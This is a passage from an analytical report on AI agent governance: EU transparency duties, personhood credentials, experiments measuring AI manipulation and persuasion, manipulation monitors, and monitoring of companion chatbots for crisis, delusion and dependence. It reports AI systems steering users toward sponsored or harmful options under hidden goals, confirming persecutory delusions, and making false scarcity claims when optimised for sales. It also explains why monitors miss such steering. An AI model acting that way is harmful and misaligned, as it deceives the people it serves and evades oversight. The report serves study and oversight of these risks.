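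For Article 50, the European Union's amendments to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only the requirement for machine-readable marks, and only for older systems, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. The long postponements, of 16 and 12 months, apply to high-risk systems, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Chatbot operators therefore can't rely on the amendments to delay telling people that the chatbot is an AI.

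That notice must come at the start of the first interaction. It covers systems made for a genuine two-way exchange between the AI itself and a human, so it doesn't apply to agents that talk only to other agents. The Commission's guidelines include bots on social networks among their examples, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. A provider can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, but the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Forkast reported that the draft guidelines also required agents to name the person or organisation they act for, but the Commission's later explanation doesn't mention that duty.

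The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July but said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. Its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the other language versions. The duties in the Act didn't depend on the guidelines being adopted.

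Providers have the duty to inform people, so the makers of business agents can no longer simply leave it to their customers, as many did when Staufer and colleagues compiled their index. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The car-park accounts show the limits of the rules. If a resident runs them for personal reasons, the deployer's duties don't apply. A public relations firm would count as a deployer, and parking policy is plausibly a matter of public interest, but the firm could avoid labelling its texts by having a knowledgeable person review their substance. Any operator who wants to deceive can also ignore the law, and somebody then has to find the accounts before it can be enforced.

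### Whether a notice changes what people do

The Commission expects people who know they are talking to an AI to make informed decisions and adjust their trust, but its explanation cites no experiment that tests this. In research mentioned by Adler and colleagues, people in online discussions responded with more empathy to users whose profile picture showed a face. Adler and colleagues think a mark for verified humans might have a similar effect. This research concerns signs of humanity, so it can't establish that a notice disclosing an AI has the opposite effect.

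An AI label probably matters most when an argument persuades because of who seems to be making it. The invented nurse's complaint is persuasive partly because she seems to have walked to her car after a night shift, and a label would remove that impression. The shopping assistant never hid that it was an AI, so a label would tell its customer nothing new. Users may also pay less attention to a label that appears above every chat, just as the paid testers who approved a coding agent's commands caught fewer dangerous ones as the session went on. Once honest agents carry labels, people may also mistake an unlabelled agent for a human.

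An operator can test its own notice by showing some applicants the standard notice and repeating it to others just before the assistant asks for personal details. It can't lawfully leave the notice out for comparison. It should count how many people in each group answer the request, since people who say they saw a notice may not have acted on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share who answer from 30% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,250 applicants in each group. At two requests a day, the letting agency would take more than three years to reach that number, so the company that supplies the assistant to many agencies is better placed to run the test.

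### Anonymity, exclusion and power

The case for personhood credentials rests largely on what online services might use instead. Adler and colleagues fear that if fake accounts overwhelm these services, they will demand everyone's legal identity, and point to a Chinese proposal to link online activity to legal identities. A credential that reveals only that its holder is human would let a dissident answer an accusation of being a bot while staying anonymous. It could also help some of the 3.3 billion people who, by an estimate Adler and colleagues cite, have no official digital identity for online transactions.

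Suppose twenty real residents and the operator's forty accounts complain about parking, and 70% of the residents hold a credential. If the operator has no helpers, the council would see 14 verified complaints from real residents and at most three from the operator. Counting only verified complaints would raise the genuine share from 33% to at least 82%, but would exclude the six real residents without a credential.

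Those six are unlikely to be random. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues expect refugees to have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. Older people may give up on the procedure. Others will stay away because they suspect their posts can be traced, and they have some reason for caution, since a website can still recognise a visitor's browser.

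Making the credential optional helps less than it seems. Adler and colleagues apply an argument from economics to agents, in which those with trustworthy owners verify first because they have the most to gain. The average trustworthiness of the unverified agents then falls, which gives the next most trustworthy a reason to verify, and so on until an agent's staying unverified suggests that its owner has something to hide. The argument depends on everyone being able to verify easily. Where they can't, people without documents come under the same suspicion as fraudsters.

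The objection about power concerns the issuers. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. A dishonest issuer could create forty credentials for people who don't exist, and the system's privacy would make them hard to trace. Services also gain power, because a person whom a site suspends by mistake can't just open a new account. World adds a financial interest, since it raised $52.5 million in 2026 by selling its own cryptocurrency. Adler, Hitzig and a third author gave their affiliation as OpenAI, which is run by Altman, a co-founder of World. But their paper endorses no particular system, and it warns that cryptocurrencies can complicate the relationship between an issuer and its users.

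Defenders respond by proposing several competing issuers, outside audits and storing as little data as possible. Competition protects people only if services accept more than one issuer, but a large platform may find it cheaper to accept just one. Signed requests and agent identifiers could also push people towards a few certified companies.

These objections are weaker when a service asks for a credential only where the number of people matters, such as in a poll, a petition or a free trial. The town forum could let anyone read and post, and ask for a credential from any of several issuers only when the council wants to count opinions. It should also accept a resident who comes to the town hall with a neighbour to vouch for her.

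## Measuring subtle manipulation of decisions

An agent that passes every identity check can still steer customers towards whatever earns its operator the most. Operators already have a commercial incentive to do this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

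### Persuasion, manipulation and error

Suppose the assistant recommends the more expensive of two kettles. If it points out that this kettle has a longer guarantee, it is using rational persuasion, because it gives the customer a reason she can weigh for herself. If it claims that only one is left when the shop has hundreds, it is manipulating her. If it misreads a two-year guarantee as five years, it is making an error, which may also lead her to buy the wrong kettle but is not an attempt to steer her.

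*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. It distinguishes two kinds of harm. Any attempt at manipulation does *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's judgement. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

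The word "deliberately" is disputable, since a model trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them without anyone planning it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) emphasises covert influence towards a hidden objective. That would exclude an assistant that tells customers it earns commission and then frightens them into buying. A definition based on outcomes would exclude failed attempts. For monitoring, it is safer to count any influence that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses, even if it was unintended or unsuccessful. That includes true statements that exploit a weakness, such as the shopping assistant's well-timed reminders.

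Manipulation is easier to tell apart from error when there are many mistakes to examine, because honest mistakes shouldn't consistently favour one side. If an assistant made 20 mistakes about products, and each was equally likely to go either way, at least 17 would favour the sponsor only about once in 800 cases. An out-of-date price list could also produce a one-sided pattern, so an investigator should check the assistant's sources before accusing anyone.

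### Experiments on money, health and shopping

Sabour and colleagues divided 233 people into six groups of about 39. Participants faced imaginary situations about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked to one of three agents and rated the options again. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

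| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both versions. Also giving the agent a list of tactics made almost no difference. A hidden sales target may be enough to produce manipulation, so an operator can't rule it out by checking that the agent's instructions contain no manipulative techniques.

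Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, or read cards that argued for one side. One version of the model had a covert goal and was told not to deceive. Another was also told to use manipulative tactics. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many people who initially disagreed with the promoted side switched to it.

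| Subject | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The two versions of the model differed significantly only on supplements. In the investment task, 52% of people staked a bonus payment on their chosen strategy after the cards, compared with 60% and 62% after the two kinds of conversation. But nobody talked to a version that was simply trying to help, so these figures can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of talking to an AI. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

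*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the shopping assistant. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

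| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. The experiment didn't control when the models used these techniques, so it doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choices. But it suggests that a monitor should check what an agent leaves out about rival products as well as what it says about sponsored ones.

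### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

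Two releases of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by roughly three points, apparently because of their later training. An operator that switches model versions may therefore change its agent's influence without editing the agent's instructions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to persuade. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human.

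| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but restricting the AI to human speed and message length did. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

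These experiments measured persuasion, which isn't always manipulation. But participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A monitor that measured only how much opinions changed couldn't distinguish honest argument from deception.

### From paid studies to ordinary use

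The participants in these studies were paid and attentive. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which few people would give to an unwanted sales pitch or a stranger's political message. The choices were also hypothetical or involved little money, and people may be more careful with a year's rent than with the price of an e-book.

Effects on opinions fade as well, but a seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

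Ordinary use could also make an agent more influential. It may talk to the same person every day, remember their worries and earn their trust, while most participants in these studies had no history with the agent. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, but a real advertiser would match products to customers. Field evidence is scarce, partly because people in ordinary life have not agreed to be studied, as the dispute over the Zurich experiment on Reddit showed. An operator can use the studies of paid participants to decide what to look for, but has to measure how large the effect is in its own service.

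### Labelling tactics in single messages

The most direct way to monitor for manipulation is to use a classifier to detect known tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

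On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the classifier had 93.8% recall, 92.8% precision and 94.8% accuracy (the share of all answers that were right). If those figures pool all eight tactics, about 39% of the examples contained a tactic and the false positive rate was about 4.6%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 17% if only 1% of an agent's messages contained a tactic.

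Results were much worse on harder examples. On messages that an earlier classifier had flagged, accuracy was 57% and precision 70%, judged against two people's labels. For a small number of these messages, the researchers also measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the classifier and −0.046 between experts and laypeople, both close to chance. The sample deliberately omitted obvious negatives, which makes agreement harder, but operators would send reviewers this kind of case.

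This is hard to measure partly because the words alone may not show whether a message is manipulative, as with the letting assistant's claim about a rival couple. A warning about a real danger may also resemble an appeal to fear.

Google DeepMind's list of eight tactics also leaves gaps. It doesn't include charm, flattery or describing a rival product in a dull way. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the agent with psychological tactics used *pleasure induction*, or trying to make people feel good, in 46% of its replies about emotional problems, and guilt trips in 5%.

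Counting tactics doesn't measure influence either. In the policy experiment, the model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal, yet the two versions changed people's minds at similar rates. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but these are correlations, and the model may have used such appeals more with people who resisted. Tactic labels are best used to choose which messages to review alongside the agent's records.

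### Searching many conversations for patterns

Some harm becomes visible only over a whole conversation, for example when a user gradually stops making her own decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The Anthropic-led team used Clio to protect privacy and looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

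- *Reality distortion*: the AI may give the user false beliefs. In severe cases, it confirms delusions or invents information.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages for her.

A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked the moderate and severe conversations for signs that the harm had happened, such as an expression of regret.

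| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for value judgement or action distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

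In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word, and some later regretted sending them. Reality distortion came more often from excessive agreement with users' beliefs than from invented facts. These patterns include manipulation but are broader, since users can give up their own judgement even when the AI isn't trying to override it.

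The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The true rates could be higher, because users who never return to express regret leave no sign of harm, and the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. They could also be lower. Only about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) were classified as severe, and if the classifier wrongly called one harmless conversation in 2,000 severe, about 750 of these would be false alarms.

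The published validation doesn't rule that out. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe ones. An operator that copies the method should report precision and recall separately for the severe level.

Monitoring should also compare rates within the same topic, because a rise in the overall rate may mean only that more people are asking about relationships and fewer about software. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who give feedback had changed.

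### Comparing people who receive different versions

A *randomised comparison* measures influence directly. An operator randomly assigns customers to different versions of an agent and compares their choices. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike on average.

Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new version of its assistant steers customers. With the old version, 30% choose a sponsored product. With the new one, 32% do. If p₁ and p₂ are these two shares, the number of customers needed in each group is about

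n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions have the same effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The required sample is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2176) / 0.0004, or about 8,400 people in each group. The same two-percentage-point difference would change 20,000 choices across a million customers.

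| Share choosing a sponsored product | People needed in each group | Choices changed per million customers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 31% | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 30% to 32% | 8,400 | 20,000 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,400 | 50,000 |
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 100,000 |

The e-book experiment had too few people to reliably detect a small effect. Sponsored books had a 26.8% share when a chatbot placed them first and a 22.4% share when a search page did. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers couldn't distinguish this 4.4-point difference from chance. They would have needed about 1,500 per group. They had planned the experiment to detect effects of about ten points, so the result doesn't establish that placement has no effect.

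A shop can run the comparison as follows.

1. *Choose the outcome first.* Record what counts as a sponsored choice and how many customers will take part.
2. *Assign customers, not conversations.* Someone who returns the next day should get the same version.
3. *Keep everything else the same.* Both groups should see the same products and prices during the same weeks.
4. *Choose sponsored products at random, if possible.* Customers then have no reason on average to prefer them on merit.
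5. *Count everyone assigned.* If pushy messages drive some customers away, leaving those customers out would distort the comparison.
6. *Wait for the planned number.* Checking every day and stopping at the first significant result causes extra false alarms.

A shop with 1,000 customers a day would need about 17 days.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. If the new version raised sponsored choices from 30% to 80% among the 2% of customers who are most anxious, and affected nobody else, the overall share would rise by only one percentage point. The shop should name such groups before the test. If it tested 20 unrelated groups afterwards at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

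A difference between the groups shows influence, but that influence may come from better advice rather than manipulation. Choosing the sponsored items at random makes better advice a less likely explanation, and later behaviour can help to distinguish the two. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for $1, then offered the exchange again after revealing which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, a change that was not significant. A shop could compare returns, cancellations and complaints between groups.

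### Why reading transcripts could miss the change

Of 100 customers who use the shop's new version, 32 choose a sponsored product. If the assistant only moves customers toward sponsored products and never away from them, 30 of the 32 would have chosen one anyway. A reviewer who reads those 32 conversations would have to find the two customers whose choice the assistant changed. Transcripts don't record what a customer would otherwise have bought, so the two may look just like the other 30.

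The assistant's messages may look innocent too. In the e-book experiment, the persuasive chatbot used an average of 67 more words to describe sponsored books than other books, and 29 more when told to hide its intent. Someone reading one conversation would see only that the assistant said more about one book. Across thousands of conversations with randomly chosen sponsors, a program could detect the imbalance, and the operator could then investigate how the agent steers people. The operator would still need the randomised comparison to measure the size of the effect.

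### Missing ground truth

Calculating a monitor's recall and precision requires cases in which someone knows whether manipulation occurred, and hardly anyone, including the customer, knows that.

Users' opinions of an agent are a poor substitute for measuring its effect on their decisions. In the financial part of Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 87% of participants rated the agent with only a hidden aim as helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers did not ask about this directly.

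Simulated users don't solve the problem either, because tests that use them can compare how models behave but can't show that a person would have changed her mind. In *CogManip* (2026), which tested 13 models, GPT-4o played the human user and also judged whether the model had manipulated it. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies to simulated users when they told the model to manipulate, compared with 30.3% in conversations with real people.

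As with other alarms, an operator can stage some known cases of manipulation by giving a test agent a hidden instruction to favour one product. But this measures recall only for the kind of manipulation the operator thought of.

### Goals that reward manipulation

An agent may become manipulative because its operator rewards results without checking how it gets them. Hackenburg and colleagues demonstrated a possible mechanism in 2025. They trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the agent drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. This raised a small open-weight model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with that of a much larger commercial model.

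A shop could use the same procedure to maximise sales or time spent chatting. If false claims of scarcity sold more kettles, the program would make such claims more often, even if nobody had told it to lie. Maximising chat time can also encourage emotional dependence.

Asking users for ratings may not prevent manipulation. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. They suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's longer-term interests, though some users may sincerely want to hand over decisions. An operator should therefore log what it trains or selects its agent to maximise, and also track a measure that manipulation would worsen, such as the share of purchases that customers return within a month.

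### The ethics of testing on people

Researchers who study manipulation have to expose people to it. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with conditions that might make them vulnerable, used imaginary choices, and explained the good option afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues invented the supplements and investment funds, and ended with an explanation and a compulsory quiz on it. Participants in the e-book study had agreed in advance to studies involving deception. These protections also make the experiments less like ordinary life.

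A company testing its own customers has usually not asked for their informed consent, and a line in its terms of service is weak evidence of it. The least objectionable test is often to remove a suspected feature for half the customers, since this gives nobody a more manipulative agent than before. Removing the feature for everyone, as critics may propose, is better when a mistake could harm someone's savings or health. For a smaller decision, such as which kettle to buy, a test in which the feature changes two choices in 100 would affect about 168 of the 8,400 people who keep it, while leaving it in place untested could affect 20,000 in a million.

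The test data also need protection. Researchers withheld most of the transcripts from the 2026 persuasion study, partly because others could use conversations labeled with their outcomes to train more persuasive models. A shop that records which messages changed customers' choices creates the same kind of training material.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Akbulut and colleagues therefore describe the Act's approach as based mainly on outcomes.

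Under the first ban, a regulator has to show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A randomised comparison is good evidence of this for a group, but it can't identify which customers have a complaint.

Significant harm is also hard to prove. If 20,000 customers each paid £5 too much, the total would be £100,000, but no individual loss would look significant. The ban covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so it could be argued that the small losses should be added together. The case would be easier to prove if a few vulnerable customers had lost a great deal, provided the test was designed to find them.

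A manipulative technique may be hard to prove when each message is true. The Act covers systems whose effect is to distort behaviour as well as those with that objective, so a regulator does not have to find an instruction to manipulate. It still needs the agent's instructions, training goals and test results, most of which the operator holds. An operator that measures its agent's influence may produce evidence against itself, while one that never tests can say it knew of no effect. Regulators could reduce the advantage of not testing by requiring these tests for agents that sell products or give financial advice.

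## Watching companion chatbots for early signs of harm

A companion chatbot can harm a user by agreeing with her fears or taking the place of her friends, even if it has nothing to sell and no hidden aim. A monitor therefore has to read both sides of the conversation. For example, if a user writes that her neighbours are sending her messages through the wall, the monitor should check whether the chatbot asks how she has been sleeping or asks what the messages say, which could reinforce her belief.

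### What the monitor looks for

| Concern | What one message may show | What may show only over weeks | How the chatbot can make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal intent | A stated plan or a wish to die | Growing hopelessness, then practical questions about what happens afterwards | Missing the hint, or answering a dangerous request |
| Delusional beliefs | A claim that somebody is inserting thoughts into the user's head | A belief that takes in more and more people and events | Confirming the belief and adding detail |
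| Dependence | A remark that the chatbot is better company than people | Longer sessions and fewer mentions of friends | Flattering the user, or pleading with her to stay |
| The user is a child | A stated age or school year | Homework, exams and school holidays | Offering romantic role-play |

Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening. In the first week he mentions his choir and his sister. By the third week he has given up the choir, and in the fifth he asks who takes in a dog when its owner dies. A classifier that read only the last message might treat it as a question about pets. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same difficulty and adds that warning signs may be spread over separate conversations.

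None of these signs is a diagnosis. The widower may have left the choir because of a bad knee.

### From a message to an alert

A full procedure has six steps, and most conversations never get past the second.

1. *Score each message.* A classifier estimates how likely the message is to show one of the four concerns.
2. *Score the conversation.* Software combines the message scores with earlier ones, so that weak signs can add up.
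3. *Change the response.* The chatbot slows down, declines dangerous requests, or hands over to a more careful model.
4. *Refer the user.* The chatbot gives the number of a crisis line.
5. *Ask a person to review.* A trained reviewer reads the conversation and decides how serious it is.
6. *Alert somebody.* The company contacts a parent, a person the user has chosen, or the police.

One simple way to do the second step is to let old concern fade gradually:

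R(t) = 0.8 × R(t−1) + x(t).

x(t) is the day's level of concern, from 0 to 1, and R is the running score. If the threshold is 1.2, one day at 0.3 doesn't trigger an alarm, but R passes the threshold on the eighth such day in a row. A single day can't push R past the threshold on its own, so an explicit statement of intent needs a separate rule that bypasses the running score.

OpenAI's version of the second step uses *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or dependence, which also tend to build up slowly.

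For the third step, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) covers the last two steps. An adult can name another adult as a trusted contact, who has to accept. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that mentions self-harm and suggests checking in. The message includes none of the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar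 alerts.

### How many users show such signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's October 2025 estimates. The last column applies them to roughly 800 million weekly users, the figure used for the same calculation in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
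|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each concern, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated what share of its traffic matched them. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially as its methods and users change. The categories overlap, so the last column can't be summed to get the number of people in distress. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of true cases, but it did not publish precision or recall.

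Without those two figures, we can't rule out that the true shares are very different from the reported ones. If the detector found every true case but also flagged 0.1% of everybody else, a true share of 0.05% would be reported as about 0.15%. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the cases, a reported share of 0.15% would mean a true share of 0.3%.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company's posts on the subject that February and May gave no new percentages. If the October share for suicidal planning still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 1.2 million of them and about 900,000 other users. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take about 5,000 full-time staff. A small team can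 therefore review only a tiny fraction of the flags, and automated steps have to handle the rest.

Error rates for single messages can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 and a user sends 50 harmless messages a week. If the errors are independent, the user has a 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week. Across 900 million such users, that is about 4.5 million people wrongly flagged each week. An operator should ask for the false positive rate per user per week, since a person receives the alert.

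### Testing crisis recognition in long conversations

In OpenAI's October 2025 tests, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, an automated grader scored 91% of the new model's replies as compliant with OpenAI's rules, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI also reports that the new model was over 95% reliable in long conversations it chose because they were likely to go wrong.

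The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so the standard behind these scores is disputed. The automated grader measures whether replies comply with OpenAI's own definitions, not whether they helped anyone.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52% respectively. The company gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A model that already responded safely 95% of the time couldn't improve by 50%, so the May tests must have used harder cases or a different way of scoring.

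OpenAI also rated the safety summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary can affect later conversations. For example, a false note that the widower had spoken of suicide would affect how the chatbot treated him from then on.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself and chose the scenarios. An outside tester could measure the effect of conversation length by staging each warning sign twice, once near the start of a conversation and once after a hundred messages of ordinary talk. If the chatbot missed none of 300 late signs, the tester could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 100 such signs. The test should also include long conversations with no danger, because otherwise a chatbot that gave out a crisis number every time somebody felt sad would get a perfect score.

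### What is known about dependence

OpenAI defines emotional reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that its October update cut undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80%. This figure measures changes in ChatGPT's replies, not whether users then spent more time with their friends.

Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking with people. It also cites research in which short exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults.

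The two findings are compatible, since a chatbot might comfort someone tonight and leave her with fewer friends next year. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or both. Users' approval doesn't show whether chatbots make them lonelier either, as the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest.

A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers might give half the participants a companion that encourages them to see other people and half the ordinary version, then count everybody's social contacts for several months. The usual measure of *effect size*, d, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, each group needs about

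n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

An effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, needs about 390 people in each group, and an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,570.

Such a trial would still reveal little about the worst cases. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, a trial with 780 people would include about one of them. Researchers would have to recruit heavy users on purpose, or study the records of a very large service.

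In July 2026, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, gave about ten days' notice before closing the personas that users had built. Just Security reports that some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, others were angry at losing a companion they saw as a lover, and some parents were relieved. These reactions, posted online, don't measure harm, but they show how strong the attachment can be and that sudden withdrawal can itself be a risk for a dependent user.

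### Recognising children

A service can ask for a user's age, check a document, or estimate the age from behaviour. ChatGPT may place users whom it identifies as likely under 18 in a version with less sexual, romantic and violent material, according to Just Security. A child can lie when asked, and a document check collects identity data from every adult. Estimation avoids both problems but makes mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 users were children, and an estimator had 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it would miss 10 children and put 45 adults in the children's version. Those adults would need to prove their age, so some people would still face a document check.

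Children in China can register with an adult's identity or phone number, even though the national identity system should make it easier to identify minors. ByteDance redirected Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app whose July 2026 privacy policy stated only that it "may" verify ages. Maoxiang's mode for minors could start when users said they were under age, and it left them with four personas: three teachers and a homework helper.

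### A lawsuit and a missed referral

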